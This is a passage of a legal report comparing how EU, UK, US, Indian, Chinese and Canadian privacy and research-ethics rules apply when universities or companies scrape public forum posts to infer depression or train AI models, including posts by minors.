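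Other private researchers can consider relying on legitimate interest, which public authorities cannot use when carrying out their official tasks. Scientific research often carries significant weight when a controller balances its interests against those of the people it studies. But the controller must also consider what those people reasonably expect, and the EDPB suggests asking organisations that represent them. A patients' association could help a team understand what Ana expects, but it would be less help with Ben because he does not think of himself as a patient.

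### National research laws

Article 9(2)(j) allows the use of special-category data in research if an EU or national law permits it and includes specific safeguards. The EDPB lists several such laws without assessing them, and their conditions differ:

- **Denmark** allows the use of sensitive data for studies of significant importance to society, if the study needs the data.
- **Germany's** federal law requires the controller's interest in the research to outweigh the person's interests considerably.
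- **Sweden** requires approval from its ethics authority.

For Ben, these laws matter more than the exception for data made public, because they apply regardless of what he meant to reveal. A researcher who meets their conditions could lawfully estimate his depression from posts about football. Whether that is fair to Ben depends largely on how well the safeguards work.

### Safeguards and the impact assessment

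Article 89 requires safeguards for all research on personal data, whatever its legal basis. If anonymous data would be enough for the study, researchers must use them. Otherwise they should *pseudonymise* the data, which means replacing names with codes that someone with additional information can still trace back. A study that follows people's posts over time has to link each person's posts, so it will usually need pseudonymised data. The EDPB accepts directly identifiable data only if the research strictly needs them.

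Researchers must match any further safeguards to the risks. The board's suggestions include ethics approval, secure computer systems that prevent anyone from downloading the data, penalties for trying to re-identify people, and an unconditional right to object. It also suggests promising that the results will not affect the people studied, which would be easy for a team plotting monthly averages but impossible for one that wants to send alerts, as Samaritans Radar did.

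Anyone who processes special-category data on a large scale must also carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that will reduce them. The EDPB wants researchers to consider harms beyond the loss of privacy, such as discrimination and stigma, and to include harms to relatives and friends. In a depression study, for example, researchers should consider what would happen if an employer obtained people's depression scores.

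### The duty to inform people

Under Article 14, a controller that doesn't obtain data directly from the person must tell them who is using the data, why, and where it came from. The EDPB says this also covers new data that researchers generate, such as when a researcher diagnoses someone with a psychological condition. The duty therefore applies to Ben's depression score as well as to his posts.

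A controller does not have to tell people individually that it is using their data if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has to weigh the effort against how not being told would affect people, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards it has adopted. The research guidelines suggest that data more than ten years old may qualify. A controller cannot use the exception if it can easily and lawfully obtain most people's contact details. Even when the exception applies, it has to publish the information, for example on a website.

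Researchers who study forums often don't have users' email addresses, but they do have usernames, and many platforms let users message one another. The suicide study by Shimgekar and colleagues had only 1,000 users to contact. A team with hundreds of thousands of posts has a better case for using the exception, especially if many accounts are inactive or the platform blocks mass messages.

A separate exception covers studies that would fail if people knew about them, for instance because people would change how they write. The EDPB calls this *covert research* and accepts it only where strictly necessary. The exception seems unlikely to apply to a study of old posts, since telling people about the study now can't change what they wrote in 2019, although they could delete it.

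Researchers who worry that a message about depression will upset people could describe the study without revealing anyone's score. The EDPB draws a similar distinction for medical research, where people may ask not to hear about findings on their health, but researchers must still tell them that their data is being used.

### Training commercial models

Companies that train models without doing scientific research cannot use these provisions. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 explain how the ordinary rules apply to private bodies that use scraped data for generative AI. The guidelines do not cover a company that trains a classifier whose only output is "depressed" or "not depressed", but the GDPR still applies to that company.

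Under the guidelines, most companies are expected to rely on legitimate interest. Developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but the company must also need the personal data. If synthetic data or a narrower collection would work equally well, the company does not need to scrape everything.

The company must then weigh its interest against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people whose data it takes. Paragraph 64 lists the relevant factors: the kind of website, how public the post is, whether the site tries to block scrapers, the person's relationship with the company, and characteristics of the person, such as being a minor or a public figure.

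Users can reasonably expect scraping on an open platform that warns them about it (the board's Example 4), but not on one that forbids and blocks it (Example 5). Many real platforms will fall between the two, such as one that sells posts to some AI companies while blocking others.

Example 4 gives platforms a lot of power over what users can expect. If a forum added a warning about scraping to its help pages, its users might lose the argument that they could not reasonably have expected companies they have never heard of to scrape their posts. The guidelines limit this power somewhat by stating that giving people the required information does not by itself make a use reasonable to expect. Expectations also depend on the purpose of the use. Ana might expect a company to use her posts to teach a chatbot English, but not to teach it to recognise depressed customers.

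A company can improve its case with safeguards that go beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests letting people opt out before collection begins, and excluding sites with sensitive subject matter or pages that require a login. Excluding login pages would leave out some posts that this report counts as public because anyone can create an account and read them. The board does not consider those posts freely accessible.

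Companies have less freedom than researchers to skip informing people individually. The board says controllers who are not doing research, archiving or statistics should not routinely rely on the disproportionate-effort exception. It accepts the exception for a developer that collects posts without direct identifiers from many sites, going back 20 years, but not for one that collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has.

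### Sensitive data collected by accident

A company that scrapes millions of pages will almost certainly collect some health data, even if it doesn't want any, and so needs an Article 9 exception. The EDPB's proposed solution draws on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 CJEU judgment about search engines.

The CJEU held that the Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine cannot check every page it indexes for such data, so in practice it has to examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal.

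The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may help AI developers if four conditions are met:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible for the developer to tell whether the data include sensitive information, and so to avoid collecting it.
4. The developer does what it can to keep sensitive data from spreading.

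A footnote defines incidental and residual collection as collection unintended by the controller that happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it. The developer must filter out sensitive data beforehand and exclude sites likely to contain them, including sites used mainly by minors. It must also delete sensitive data it finds later, stop the model from revealing any that remain and monitor its output.

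A company that deliberately scrapes a depression forum cannot meet these conditions. It chose the forum for its subject, so it intended to collect health data. It can also easily tell from the forum's name that the posts contain health data, and it has taken no measures to avoid collecting it.

The collection would not be incidental even if the company only wanted examples of informal English and had no interest in depression. The definition requires measures to keep sensitive data out, and the most obvious one was to skip the forum, since the company could have found informal English in forums on other subjects, such as cooking.

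Collection could be incidental, however, if a developer excludes health forums and filters its data but still picks up a post in which Ana mentions her diagnosis while discussing football. The same could be true of Ben's posts if they count as health data only because a model can infer depression from them. But if the developer later fine-tunes its model to make such inferences, its processing of health data is no longer incidental.

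The first condition is the weakest part of the EDPB's argument. A search engine links to pages on other people's websites and can remove a link on request. A model learns patterns from the text itself, and its developer cannot easily remove one person's data from it. The guidelines do not explain which similarities would be enough, so a court could decide that *GC and Others* does not apply to training. Many developers would then struggle to find any Article 9 exception for the health data in their training sets.

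### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package's promoters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). A new Article 88c would state that companies may use legitimate interest as a basis for developing and running AI. The package would also add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR.

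The most important change for health data is a new Article 9 exception for AI. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from other people. The exception resembles the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others* but would give that reading a firmer basis in law. A company that deliberately scraped a depression forum would probably fall outside the exception, because it would not have tried to avoid collecting health data.

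The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate such laws, rejected Article 88c in its second draft in April 2026. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the article if it came with safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. By June the idea remained only in a recital, according to the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*.

The negotiating mandate that governments agreed on 21 October (ST 14756/26) brought the provision back as Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it. People would keep a right to object. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the mandate keeps the current definition of personal data and would allow sensitive data in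 AI training with new safeguards.

During the negotiations, the first draft from the Council of the EU dropped the Commission's definition of research, a change that the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later proposal from the Council's presidency introduced a new definition based on principles much like the EDPB's six signs.

Supporters say companies need clearer rules. Noerr argues that Article 88c would reduce legal uncertainty and the reliance on consent, which it calls barely workable. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the Council's agreement would make it easier for businesses to operate across Europe while keeping privacy standards high.

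In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls the mandate a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group says companies could use decades-old posts by people who have never been their customers, and that the article's safeguards only repeat duties already in the GDPR. In March, Latvia argued in comments to the Council of the EU (2026) that a special exception for AI would undermine the principle that the GDPR treats all technologies alike.

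noyb is right that repeating existing duties protects nobody, but its claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful seems too strong. On Rudl's account, the legal basis would still be Article 6, which requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights. Since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest for some AI training, Article 88bis might change less than either side suggests. The danger is that courts could read it as a presumption in the company's favour, and then people would have to show why their rights should prevail. For Ana's diagnosis, the changes to Article 9 matter more, because legitimate interest alone can never justify using it.

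The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl reported in October that Parliament should have a position in February 2027. In early December, however, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations in Parliament had paused after disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing rules apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

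### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. A company might find this test easier to meet than the EDPB's six signs. However, a public-health study counts only if it is in the public interest, which the UK's research exception for health data also requires.

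The Act also bars researchers from relying on the research provisions if their work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. They cannot use the provisions to make decisions about a particular person either, except in approved medical research. A British team could therefore use them to track depression in a forum, but not to decide which members should receive a warning.

The Act creates a list of recognised legitimate interests, which a controller can rely on without weighing them against the person's interests. The list does not include training AI, but it does include protecting vulnerable people from harm. A charity might use that interest as the legal basis for a system like Radar, but it would still need an exception for health data.

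UK courts may consider CJEU judgments made after 2020, including those on inferred data and on Schrems's public remark, but do not have to follow them. *GC and Others* is older and remains part of UK case law, although the higher courts can depart from it.

### A university and a company collect the same posts

Suppose a Danish public university and a Danish company each scrape 50,000 recent public posts from a depression forum where Ana writes and a football forum where Ben writes. The university wants to test how well a language model can estimate depression and will publish its results as averages. The company wants to fine-tune a chatbot to recognise depressed customers and will sell it to other businesses.

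| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific research?** | Yes, if it meets the six signs | Probably not, because it is developing a product and does not plan to publish |
| **Legal basis** | Public interest, under the law that gives universities their research task | Legitimate interest, if it outweighs the posters' interests |
| **Ana's statement of her diagnosis** | Danish research law | Her explicit consent, or possibly the exception for data made public |
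| **Ben's depression score** | Danish research law, if the study is important enough and needs the score | His explicit consent |
| **Informing people** | Individual messages, or a public notice if messages would take disproportionate effort | The same, but with less room to claim disproportionate effort |
| **Impact assessment** | Required if the processing is large-scale | Required if the processing is large-scale |

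The university can probably go ahead if it follows the safeguards, but the company probably cannot, because it would have to contact Ben and get his consent. The company also cannot argue that it collected health data incidentally, since it chose a depression forum and wants its model to recognise depression.

Ben might find this distinction odd, because both models read the same posts and produce the same kind of score. The best justification is that the university's score should have no consequences for him, while the company's product is meant to affect how businesses treat people like him. That justification fails if the university leaves its scores on an unprotected server or gives them to an insurer.

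The company might instead pay the university to do the study. This could be lawful if the university chooses its own methods, controls publication and pursues a genuine scientific question. If the company writes the research plan and can suppress the paper, the study lacks the independence that the EDPB expects.

The university also could not give the posts to the company afterwards for product development, because Danish law prohibits sensitive data used under its research exception from later being used for anything other than research or statistics. Even in a country without that rule, the company would be a separate controller and would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception.

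## Public posts under United States law and in other countries

Suppose the university and the company that scraped Ana's and Ben's forums were American instead of Danish. The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The university would look first to a federal regulation on research ethics, and could probably begin without a full review or anyone's consent. The company would have to check consumer-protection law and the privacy laws of the states where the posters live. Most of those privacy laws don't cover information that people have made public.

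### The Common Rule

The *Common Rule* is a regulation on research involving people that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies. It dates from 1991 and was heavily revised in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Where it applies in full, an ethics board must approve the study and the researchers normally need informed consent. A study of public posts can avoid both requirements for several reasons.

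The Common Rule may not bind the institution doing the research. Section 101(a) of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) limits the rule to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university working on a federal grant has to comply, but a company that builds a depression detector with its investors' money usually does not. Many universities voluntarily apply the same standards to all their research.

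The work may also not count as research, because Section 102(l)(2) excludes surveillance that a public health authority carries out or commissions to follow health trends. A state health department could therefore track depression in a forum every month, or hire a contractor to do it, without treating the posters as research subjects.

Most often, though, the posters are not legally *human subjects*. If researchers never contact them, they qualify only if the study involves "identifiable private information". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) gives two examples of private information. One is information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that "no observation or recording is taking place". The other is information that someone gave for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public", such as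 a medical record.

The National Cancer Institute's *Human Subjects Considerations for Social Media Research* (2019, updated December 2023) explains to grant applicants how these definitions apply to posts. A post is public if any internet user can see it without special permission. A study that only analyses public posts has no human subjects, even if it can identify the people who wrote them. The institute's example is a study of YouTube videos. Applicants can answer "No" when the grant form asks whether the project involves human subjects, and attach a justification.

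The guidance leaves some room for doubt. A platform's terms can make posts private, and researchers should consider what people in a particular online space expect. An open depression forum with a rule against outsiders studying its members might therefore count as private. Each university's ethics board makes the final decision, and universities give their researchers different advice. Saint Joseph's University (2024) lists Twitter feeds, Facebook wall posts and open chat rooms as sources from which collecting data may not count as human subjects research. The University of Arizona's *Social Media and Research* (2024) warns that people often wrongly assume that anything on the web is public.

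### The exemption for public data

Even if a board decides that the posts are private information, Section 104(d)(4)(i) exempts *secondary research*, which reuses information that people provided for another purpose, if that information is "publicly available". It is odd to call information both private and publicly available, but an old National Institutes of Health guide, *FAQs from Applicants*, explained that "publicly available" was meant for sources such as census data.

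The exemption has no condition about harm. *Differentiating "Public" and "Private" Internet Spaces in IRB Review* (2020), a blog post from Advarra, a company that runs ethics boards, points out that the exemption covers even sensitive or stigmatising information.

The Common Rule is stricter about watching people in public places. Under section 104(d)(2), a study that observes public behaviour is exempt only if it meets one of three conditions:

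- The researcher's records do not readily identify anyone.
- Disclosing the records would not reasonably put people at legal risk or damage their finances, education, job prospects or reputation.
- An ethics board carries out a limited review of the privacy safeguards.

A researcher could download Ana's diagnosis and real name without meeting any of these conditions, but would have to meet one to write down the names of people entering a psychiatric clinic. Under the current rule, the researcher who takes notes in a public square in Kaufman's comparison could face more restrictions than one who downloads profiles.

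Even a study that needs full review can often go ahead without consent. *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media* (Coffin, 2025) lists the criteria for a waiver: the risk is minimal, researchers cannot reasonably obtain consent, and they have adequate privacy safeguards.

Ben's case is harder, because a person is also a human subject if a researcher "generates" identifiable private information about them. A depression score attached to his username looks like an example. The exemption would cover his publicly available posts, but arguably not the score. A researcher could reply that the score isn't private information, because it is neither behaviour Ben expected nobody to observe nor information he provided. But under the definition, private information "includes" those two things and may include others, so the reply does not settle the matter.

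Researchers can avoid this argument by leaving out usernames. Section 104(d)(4)(ii) exempts secondary research if the records do not readily reveal who the subjects are and the researchers neither contact nor re-identify them. This exemption would cover a study of monthly averages but not a system that sends Ben a message.

### Is the Common Rule protective enough?

In July 2022 an advisory committee to HHS warned that AI research was relying on exemptions written without AI in mind. It concluded that much of this research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people studied. Research can also harm a group, for example through profiling, without identifying any of its members.

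Ethics boards can do little about harm to groups. Under Section 111(a)(2), they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, although they can count the value of the knowledge gained among its benefits. For example, if a university publishes a depression detector and employers later use it to screen job applicants, the board that reviewed the study was not supposed to count that use as a risk.

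Coffin, who works for a commercial ethics board, argues that researchers should treat posts as private even when anyone can read them. If boards adopted this view, they would review more of these studies, but researchers would probably still not ask most posters for consent. The advisory committee thought that AI research needing full review would very likely qualify for a waiver of consent. The main benefit would be that someone outside the research team checked the safeguards. The board could also ask for a public notice or a way to opt out, both of which Coffin recommends when researchers do not obtain consent.

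By contrast, HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions for some low-risk research. The wider federal regulatory plan came out on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026). *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS was still working on its proposal on 20 September. Wider exemptions might not change much for studies of public posts, since most of these already avoid full review.

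### Why HIPAA does not reach posts

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, protects the record of Ana's diagnosis in her doctor's files but not her post. HIPAA applies mainly to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It does not normally apply to social networks or to companies that scrape them for their own purposes.

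The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) begins with a finding that people in the state expect laws such as HIPAA to protect their health data, although HIPAA often does not cover apps and websites. Bonnie Kaplan, a bioethics scholar at Yale, says in *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry* that social-media posts generally have no privacy protection, even when they are about someone's health.

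The law can therefore protect the same fact differently depending on where it appears. Under HIPAA, a hospital that wants to use Ana's medical record for research generally needs her authorisation or a waiver from a board, but a laboratory that finds the same diagnosis on Reddit needs neither. Coffin thinks waivers are easier to justify for medical records, because patients know that their records are confidential and the law protects them from misuse. Posters have no such protection, so a waiver removes one of the few safeguards they might have had.

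Ben has never seen a doctor about depression, so there is no record for HIPAA to protect. If a company gives him a depression score, HIPAA does not cover the score either, unless the company is working for a hospital or an insurer.

### State privacy laws

Several states have tried to fill this gap with consumer-privacy laws. Most of these laws exclude publicly available information, partly because the US Constitution strongly protects the freedom to collect and repeat truthful information. The exclusion usually covers Ana's diagnosis. Ben's case depends on whether a conclusion drawn from publicly available information also counts as publicly available.

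The California Consumer Privacy Act fairly clearly covers Ben's depression score, though not the public posts it was drawn from. The Act's definition of personal information excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has made available to the general public, but it includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or "predispositions". In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that an inference can be personal information even if the business drew it from public sources. The score would probably also count as sensitive, because the Act gives that status to personal information that a business collects and analyses concerning someone's health.

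This protects Ben less than it seems to, because California does not generally require businesses to get consent before making such an inference. Ben can ask a company what it has inferred about him and tell it to limit how it uses sensitive information, but only if he knows the company exists. Since 1 January 2026, California's regulations have also required businesses to assess the risks of processing sensitive personal information, whether or not Ben knows about the processing. The Act applies only to for-profit businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, so it does not bind universities.

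California's exclusion for public information is also broader than the GDPR's exception for data a person has manifestly made public. It can cover information published by someone else if the person it describes shared it with them without restricting it to a particular audience. If Ana tells her sister about a hospital stay and her sister posts about it, a company could argue that the post is public information about Ana.

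Colorado requires consent for most "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about mental health. This may not protect Ben any better than California's law does, because Colorado's rules define these as inferences based on personal data, and the state's privacy law excludes publicly available information from personal data. A company that used only Ben's public posts could argue that its score was not a sensitive data inference.

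### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington's law is the strictest of the three on health inferences. It protects information that identifies someone's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status", including information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for example by machine learning. The law defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company that calculates Ben's depression score is collecting health data about him, even though he never disclosed any.

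A company may collect such data only with the person's consent or as far as necessary to provide something they asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A company that scores Ben without his knowledge cannot meet either condition.

The law covers non-health data only if a company uses them to work out someone's health, so it does not cover Ben's posts in a study of football fans. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, explains that a record of someone buying toilet paper is not normally health data, but any conclusion a shop draws from it about their health can be. The office also counts purchases of non-prescription medicines only if the company draws an inference from them. The EU's highest court went further in the *Lindenapotheke* case, where it treated orders for such medicines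 as health data in themselves.

The Act's exclusion for public information is narrower than California's. A company must reasonably believe that the person lawfully made the information available to the general public. The information must also come from government records or "widely distributed media". Ana's post meets the first condition if she wrote it in an open forum, but a small depression forum may not be widely distributed media. If it isn't, a company would need her consent to collect even the diagnosis she stated openly. The exclusion does not cover Ben's score, because he never made it available to anyone.

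A company could argue that a score calculated entirely from public information should count as public too. The law's wording weighs against this argument, because the exclusion for public information covers what the consumer has made available, not what others can infer from it. But the attorney general's guidance does not discuss inferences from public posts, so a court might have to decide.

The law also excludes some research in the public interest, provided that an ethics board or similar body approves, monitors and governs it. Researchers at a private university that does business in Washington might not qualify for this exclusion if they relied on the federal exemption and never went to a board. A public university would avoid this problem because the law does not apply to government agencies.

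Washington's attorney general can enforce the Act, and individuals can sue under the state's consumer-protection law. The Act also covers small businesses. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, but a company that scrapes a worldwide forum may not know where the posters live. If the company does business in Washington, its safest choice is to treat every poster as covered or not to score any of them.

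### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act in states that have no such law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and it has no exception for public information. The FTC has no authority over most non-profit organisations, so its enforcement mainly affects companies.

Deception is the easier charge to prove when a company has broken a promise. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. A company that scrapes Ben's posts has probably promised him nothing, so the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the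 benefits do not outweigh. Ben cannot avoid an inference he does not know about, but the FTC would still have to identify a substantial injury, which would be easier if the company sold his score to an insurer than if it kept the score on its own server.

The FTC has treated the sale of inferences as unfair before. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's health decisions, politics and religion drawn from their phones' locations, and the company settled. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair the following month, disagreed with part of the case, arguing that the FTC Act does not limit the inferences a company may draw from data it acquired lawfully. On his view, a company that lawfully collected Ben's posts could score him without breaking the Act, unless it did something else unfair or deceptive.

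The FTC also enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell information about people for decisions on jobs, credit or insurance. The Act can apply even if the information came from public sources. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to employers without following the Act. Spokeo had compiled the profiles partly from social networks. The Act also requires employers to get a person's written permission before they buy such a report. So an American company might be free to calculate Ana's risk of relapse from her posts, but it would have to follow these rules to sell that estimate to her prospective employer.

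### India, China and Canada

India's rule on public data depends on who made the data public, China's on how the data are used, and Canada's on what kind of source they came from.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made publicly available. The Act's own example is a woman who posts her personal data on social media while blogging her views. The Act has no separate category for health data, so Ana's diagnosis gets no extra protection. The exemption does not depend on whether she understood her settings or on what the collector intends to do. Of the three, the Act is the closest to the publication argument.

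Even India's exemption does not clearly cover Ben. He made his posts public, but not a depression score inferred from them, so the Act arguably applies to the score and a company would usually need his consent. Researchers have a separate exemption if they follow government standards and do not use the data to make decisions about particular people. The Act's main provisions do not take effect until May 2027, under rules the government issued in November 2025.

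China's Personal Information Protection Law allows organisations to use information that people have made public, within a "reasonable scope", unless the person has clearly refused. Organisations need consent if the use would significantly affect the person's rights and interests. Health information is also classed as sensitive, so organisations may use it only for a specific purpose and when strictly necessary, and they generally need separate consent. The law is unclear about how the consent requirement fits with the rule for public information.

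This matters for research on Weibo because the law has no general exception for science and can apply to foreign organisations that analyse the behaviour of people in China. A team that collected users' public timelines, as Jin and colleagues did, could argue that publishing averages is within a reasonable scope and does not significantly affect anyone. The argument would be much weaker if the team released a depression label for each account, or if a company used the labels to choose its customers.

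Canada has taken a narrower view of what is public. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities reported on Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped more than three billion images from the internet to build a facial-recognition system for police. Clearview argued that it did not need consent because the images were publicly available. Canada's federal privacy law has an exception for public information, but regulations limit it to certain sources, such as directories, court records and publications like magazines, books and newspapers. The authorities decided that social-media pages did not count as publications. They also found that Clearview's purpose was inappropriate, so consent alone would not have made the practice lawful.

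The finding about purpose might not apply to depression scores, because they are not facial recognition. The finding about sources probably does apply, because it depends on where the information came from. If so, a company would need consent to collect Ana's post as well as to score Ben.

Canadian courts have only partly agreed with the authorities. A court in British Columbia upheld that province's order against Clearview in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta judge upheld most of a similar order but ruled that Alberta's narrow definition of "publication" violated freedom of expression, partly because it would also restrict ordinary search engines. The judge removed the reference to magazines, books and newspapers from the definition, so "publication" in Alberta can cover material that people deliberately post online without privacy settings. The decision did not concern the federal law.

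Canadian universities follow a separate research-ethics policy, which exempts studies of publicly accessible information from ethics review if people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. As in the United States, a university might therefore be able to study posts that a company could not collect without consent.

### Ana and Ben under each regime

The Common Rule row assumes a federally funded university. Each other row assumes a company that the row's law covers and that scrapes an open forum without asking anyone's permission.

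| Regime | Ana's stated diagnosis | Ben's depression score |
|---|---|---|
| **Common Rule** | Usually not human subjects research, or exempt | Usually the same, but the score may be new private information |
| **HIPAA** | Does not cover her post | Does not cover his posts or the score |
| **California** | Outside the privacy law, because she made it public | Covered, but he has to ask to see it or limit its use |
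| **Washington** | Outside the law if the forum is widely distributed media; otherwise needs her consent | Needs his consent |
| **FTC Act** | Allowed unless the company acts unfairly or deceptively | The same, with a stronger case against a company that sells the score |
| **India** (main provisions due in May 2027) | Outside the law, because she made it public | Probably covered, and usually needs his consent |
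| **China** | Reasonable use may be allowed unless she refuses, but health data may need separate consent | Probably needs his consent, especially if the score affects how others treat him |
| **Canada** (federal law) | Needs her consent and an appropriate purpose | Needs his consent and an appropriate purpose |

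## Minors' posts

Chloe is 15, and her posts are as easy to collect as Ana's or Ben's. Several laws protect people her age, but most of them apply to the platform she posts on and not to someone who copies her posts from it.

### What a minor can agree to

Children develop the understanding needed for valid consent only gradually, and some decisions require more of it than others. A ten-year-old can decide whether to tell a researcher about her favourite game, but she needs more maturity to decide whether a university may keep a record of her moods for 20 years.

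Some laws set an age limit, which is easy to apply but arbitrary. Others depend on the individual child's maturity. In the *Gillick* case (1985), for example, Britain's highest court ruled that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands well enough what it involves. Assessing maturity is fairer, but it requires talking to the child, which researchers who scrape forums never do.

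Adults don't foresee what a model could infer from their posts either, so treating Chloe differently needs a further reason, which is that she has more to lose. She depends on her parents for a home and can't easily leave if they react badly to what they learn. Her ideas about herself may also change, but a label she is given at 15 could stay with her for life.

### Can a teenager make health data public?

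The GDPR exception for data that a person has manifestly made public has no minimum age. One could argue that it should apply equally to teenagers and adults, because it depends on what the person intended, and a 15-year-old can intend to make something public.

The main argument against this is that Rantos justified the exception by saying people are best placed to judge the harm that disclosure could cause them, which is less true of children. It would also be odd if a girl too young to accept a social network's use of her data could lift the stricter ban on using her health data simply by posting there.

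Refusing to apply the exception to minors would still respect their choices about what to post. Chloe could post whatever she likes, and the refusal would only stop other people from relying on her post.

A fixed rule that no minor can make health data public would still go too far. A 17-year-old who campaigns under her own name for better treatment of depression, and tells her story on television, has plainly chosen to make it public. Chloe, by contrast, posted under a pseudonym on a forum for people her own age, which suggests that she wanted only some people to read her posts. Researchers should therefore assume that the exception does not cover a minor's posts unless there is clear evidence that the minor understood who would see them.

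### The European rules

Recital 38 of the GDPR says that children deserve specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. It specifically mentions the creation of "personality or user profiles", which a depression score resembles. Recitals guide how courts read the law but do not create duties, so binding protection has to come from the regulation's articles.

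Article 8, the best known of these, applies only when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to use their data. People often mistake it for a general age of consent. To use such a service's consent option, a child must be at least 16, or a parent must give or authorise the consent. Countries can set a lower limit, down to 13. Chloe could therefore agree to a social network's data use on her own in Sweden, where the limit is 13, but not in Germany, where it is 16. Whether she can join a study depends on separate national rules. Article 8 also does not apply to a laboratory that scrapes her forum, because the laboratory offers her no service and does not ask for her consent.

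Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate-interest test, is more useful to Chloe. Under it, a person's interests may override the controller's, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Her age therefore strengthens her case but does not decide it. A public university that relies on public interest does not carry out this balancing test, so in its studies her age matters mainly for the impact assessment and the safeguards.

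The EDPB goes further in its draft scraping guidelines of July 2026, telling developers of generative AI to leave out sites and social networks "used mainly by minors" (paragraph 37). A company that scrapes a site for teenagers would also be unable to argue that it collected health or sexual-orientation data there only incidentally.

The wording may not cover Chloe's forum, which might be one of thousands on a platform that mostly adults use, so that the site as a whole is not "used mainly by minors". The purpose of the advice suggests that developers should apply it to each forum separately, which is easy when the forum's name shows that it is for teenagers. In paragraph 66, the board also suggests excluding publications that could expose particular groups to abuse, prejudice or physical harm, which would be a reason to skip Chloe's forum whatever the age of its members.

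People can also ask for data from their childhood to be erased. Article 17(1)(f) covers data collected through the online services that Article 8 describes, and Recital 65 explains that people can use this right as adults. A woman of 22 could make Facebook delete what she wrote at 15. Article 17(1)(f) applies less clearly to a laboratory that copied the post, because the laboratory never offered her a service. She could instead object to its use of her data, or argue that the use was unlawful from the start. A research team can refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair the study.

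### The American rules on research with children

The US Department of Health and Human Services has extra rules, known as Subpart D, for studies of children. They define children as people too young under local law to consent to the study's procedures, so the age limit varies by state and procedure.

Adults consent to research for themselves, but under Subpart D a child's parents give *permission* and the child gives *assent*, which means actively agreeing to take part. Failing to object is not assent, so Chloe's silence about a study she has never heard of would not count. Under section 46.408(a) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), an ethics board must make sure that researchers have adequate arrangements for seeking children's assent. The board considers the children's age, maturity and psychological state when it decides whether they can assent.

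One parent's permission can be enough for a study with minimal risk, or for a riskier one that might benefit the child directly. Other studies need permission from both parents, unless one is, for example, dead, unavailable or not legally responsible for the child. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets the board waive parental permission if it "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects", for example in research on neglected or abused children. The board must then put another suitable protection in place.

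These rules seldom apply to studies of public posts, because most such studies do not go through full review. The exemption for publicly available information covers children as well as adults under Section 46.104(b)(3), which is reproduced in Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019*.

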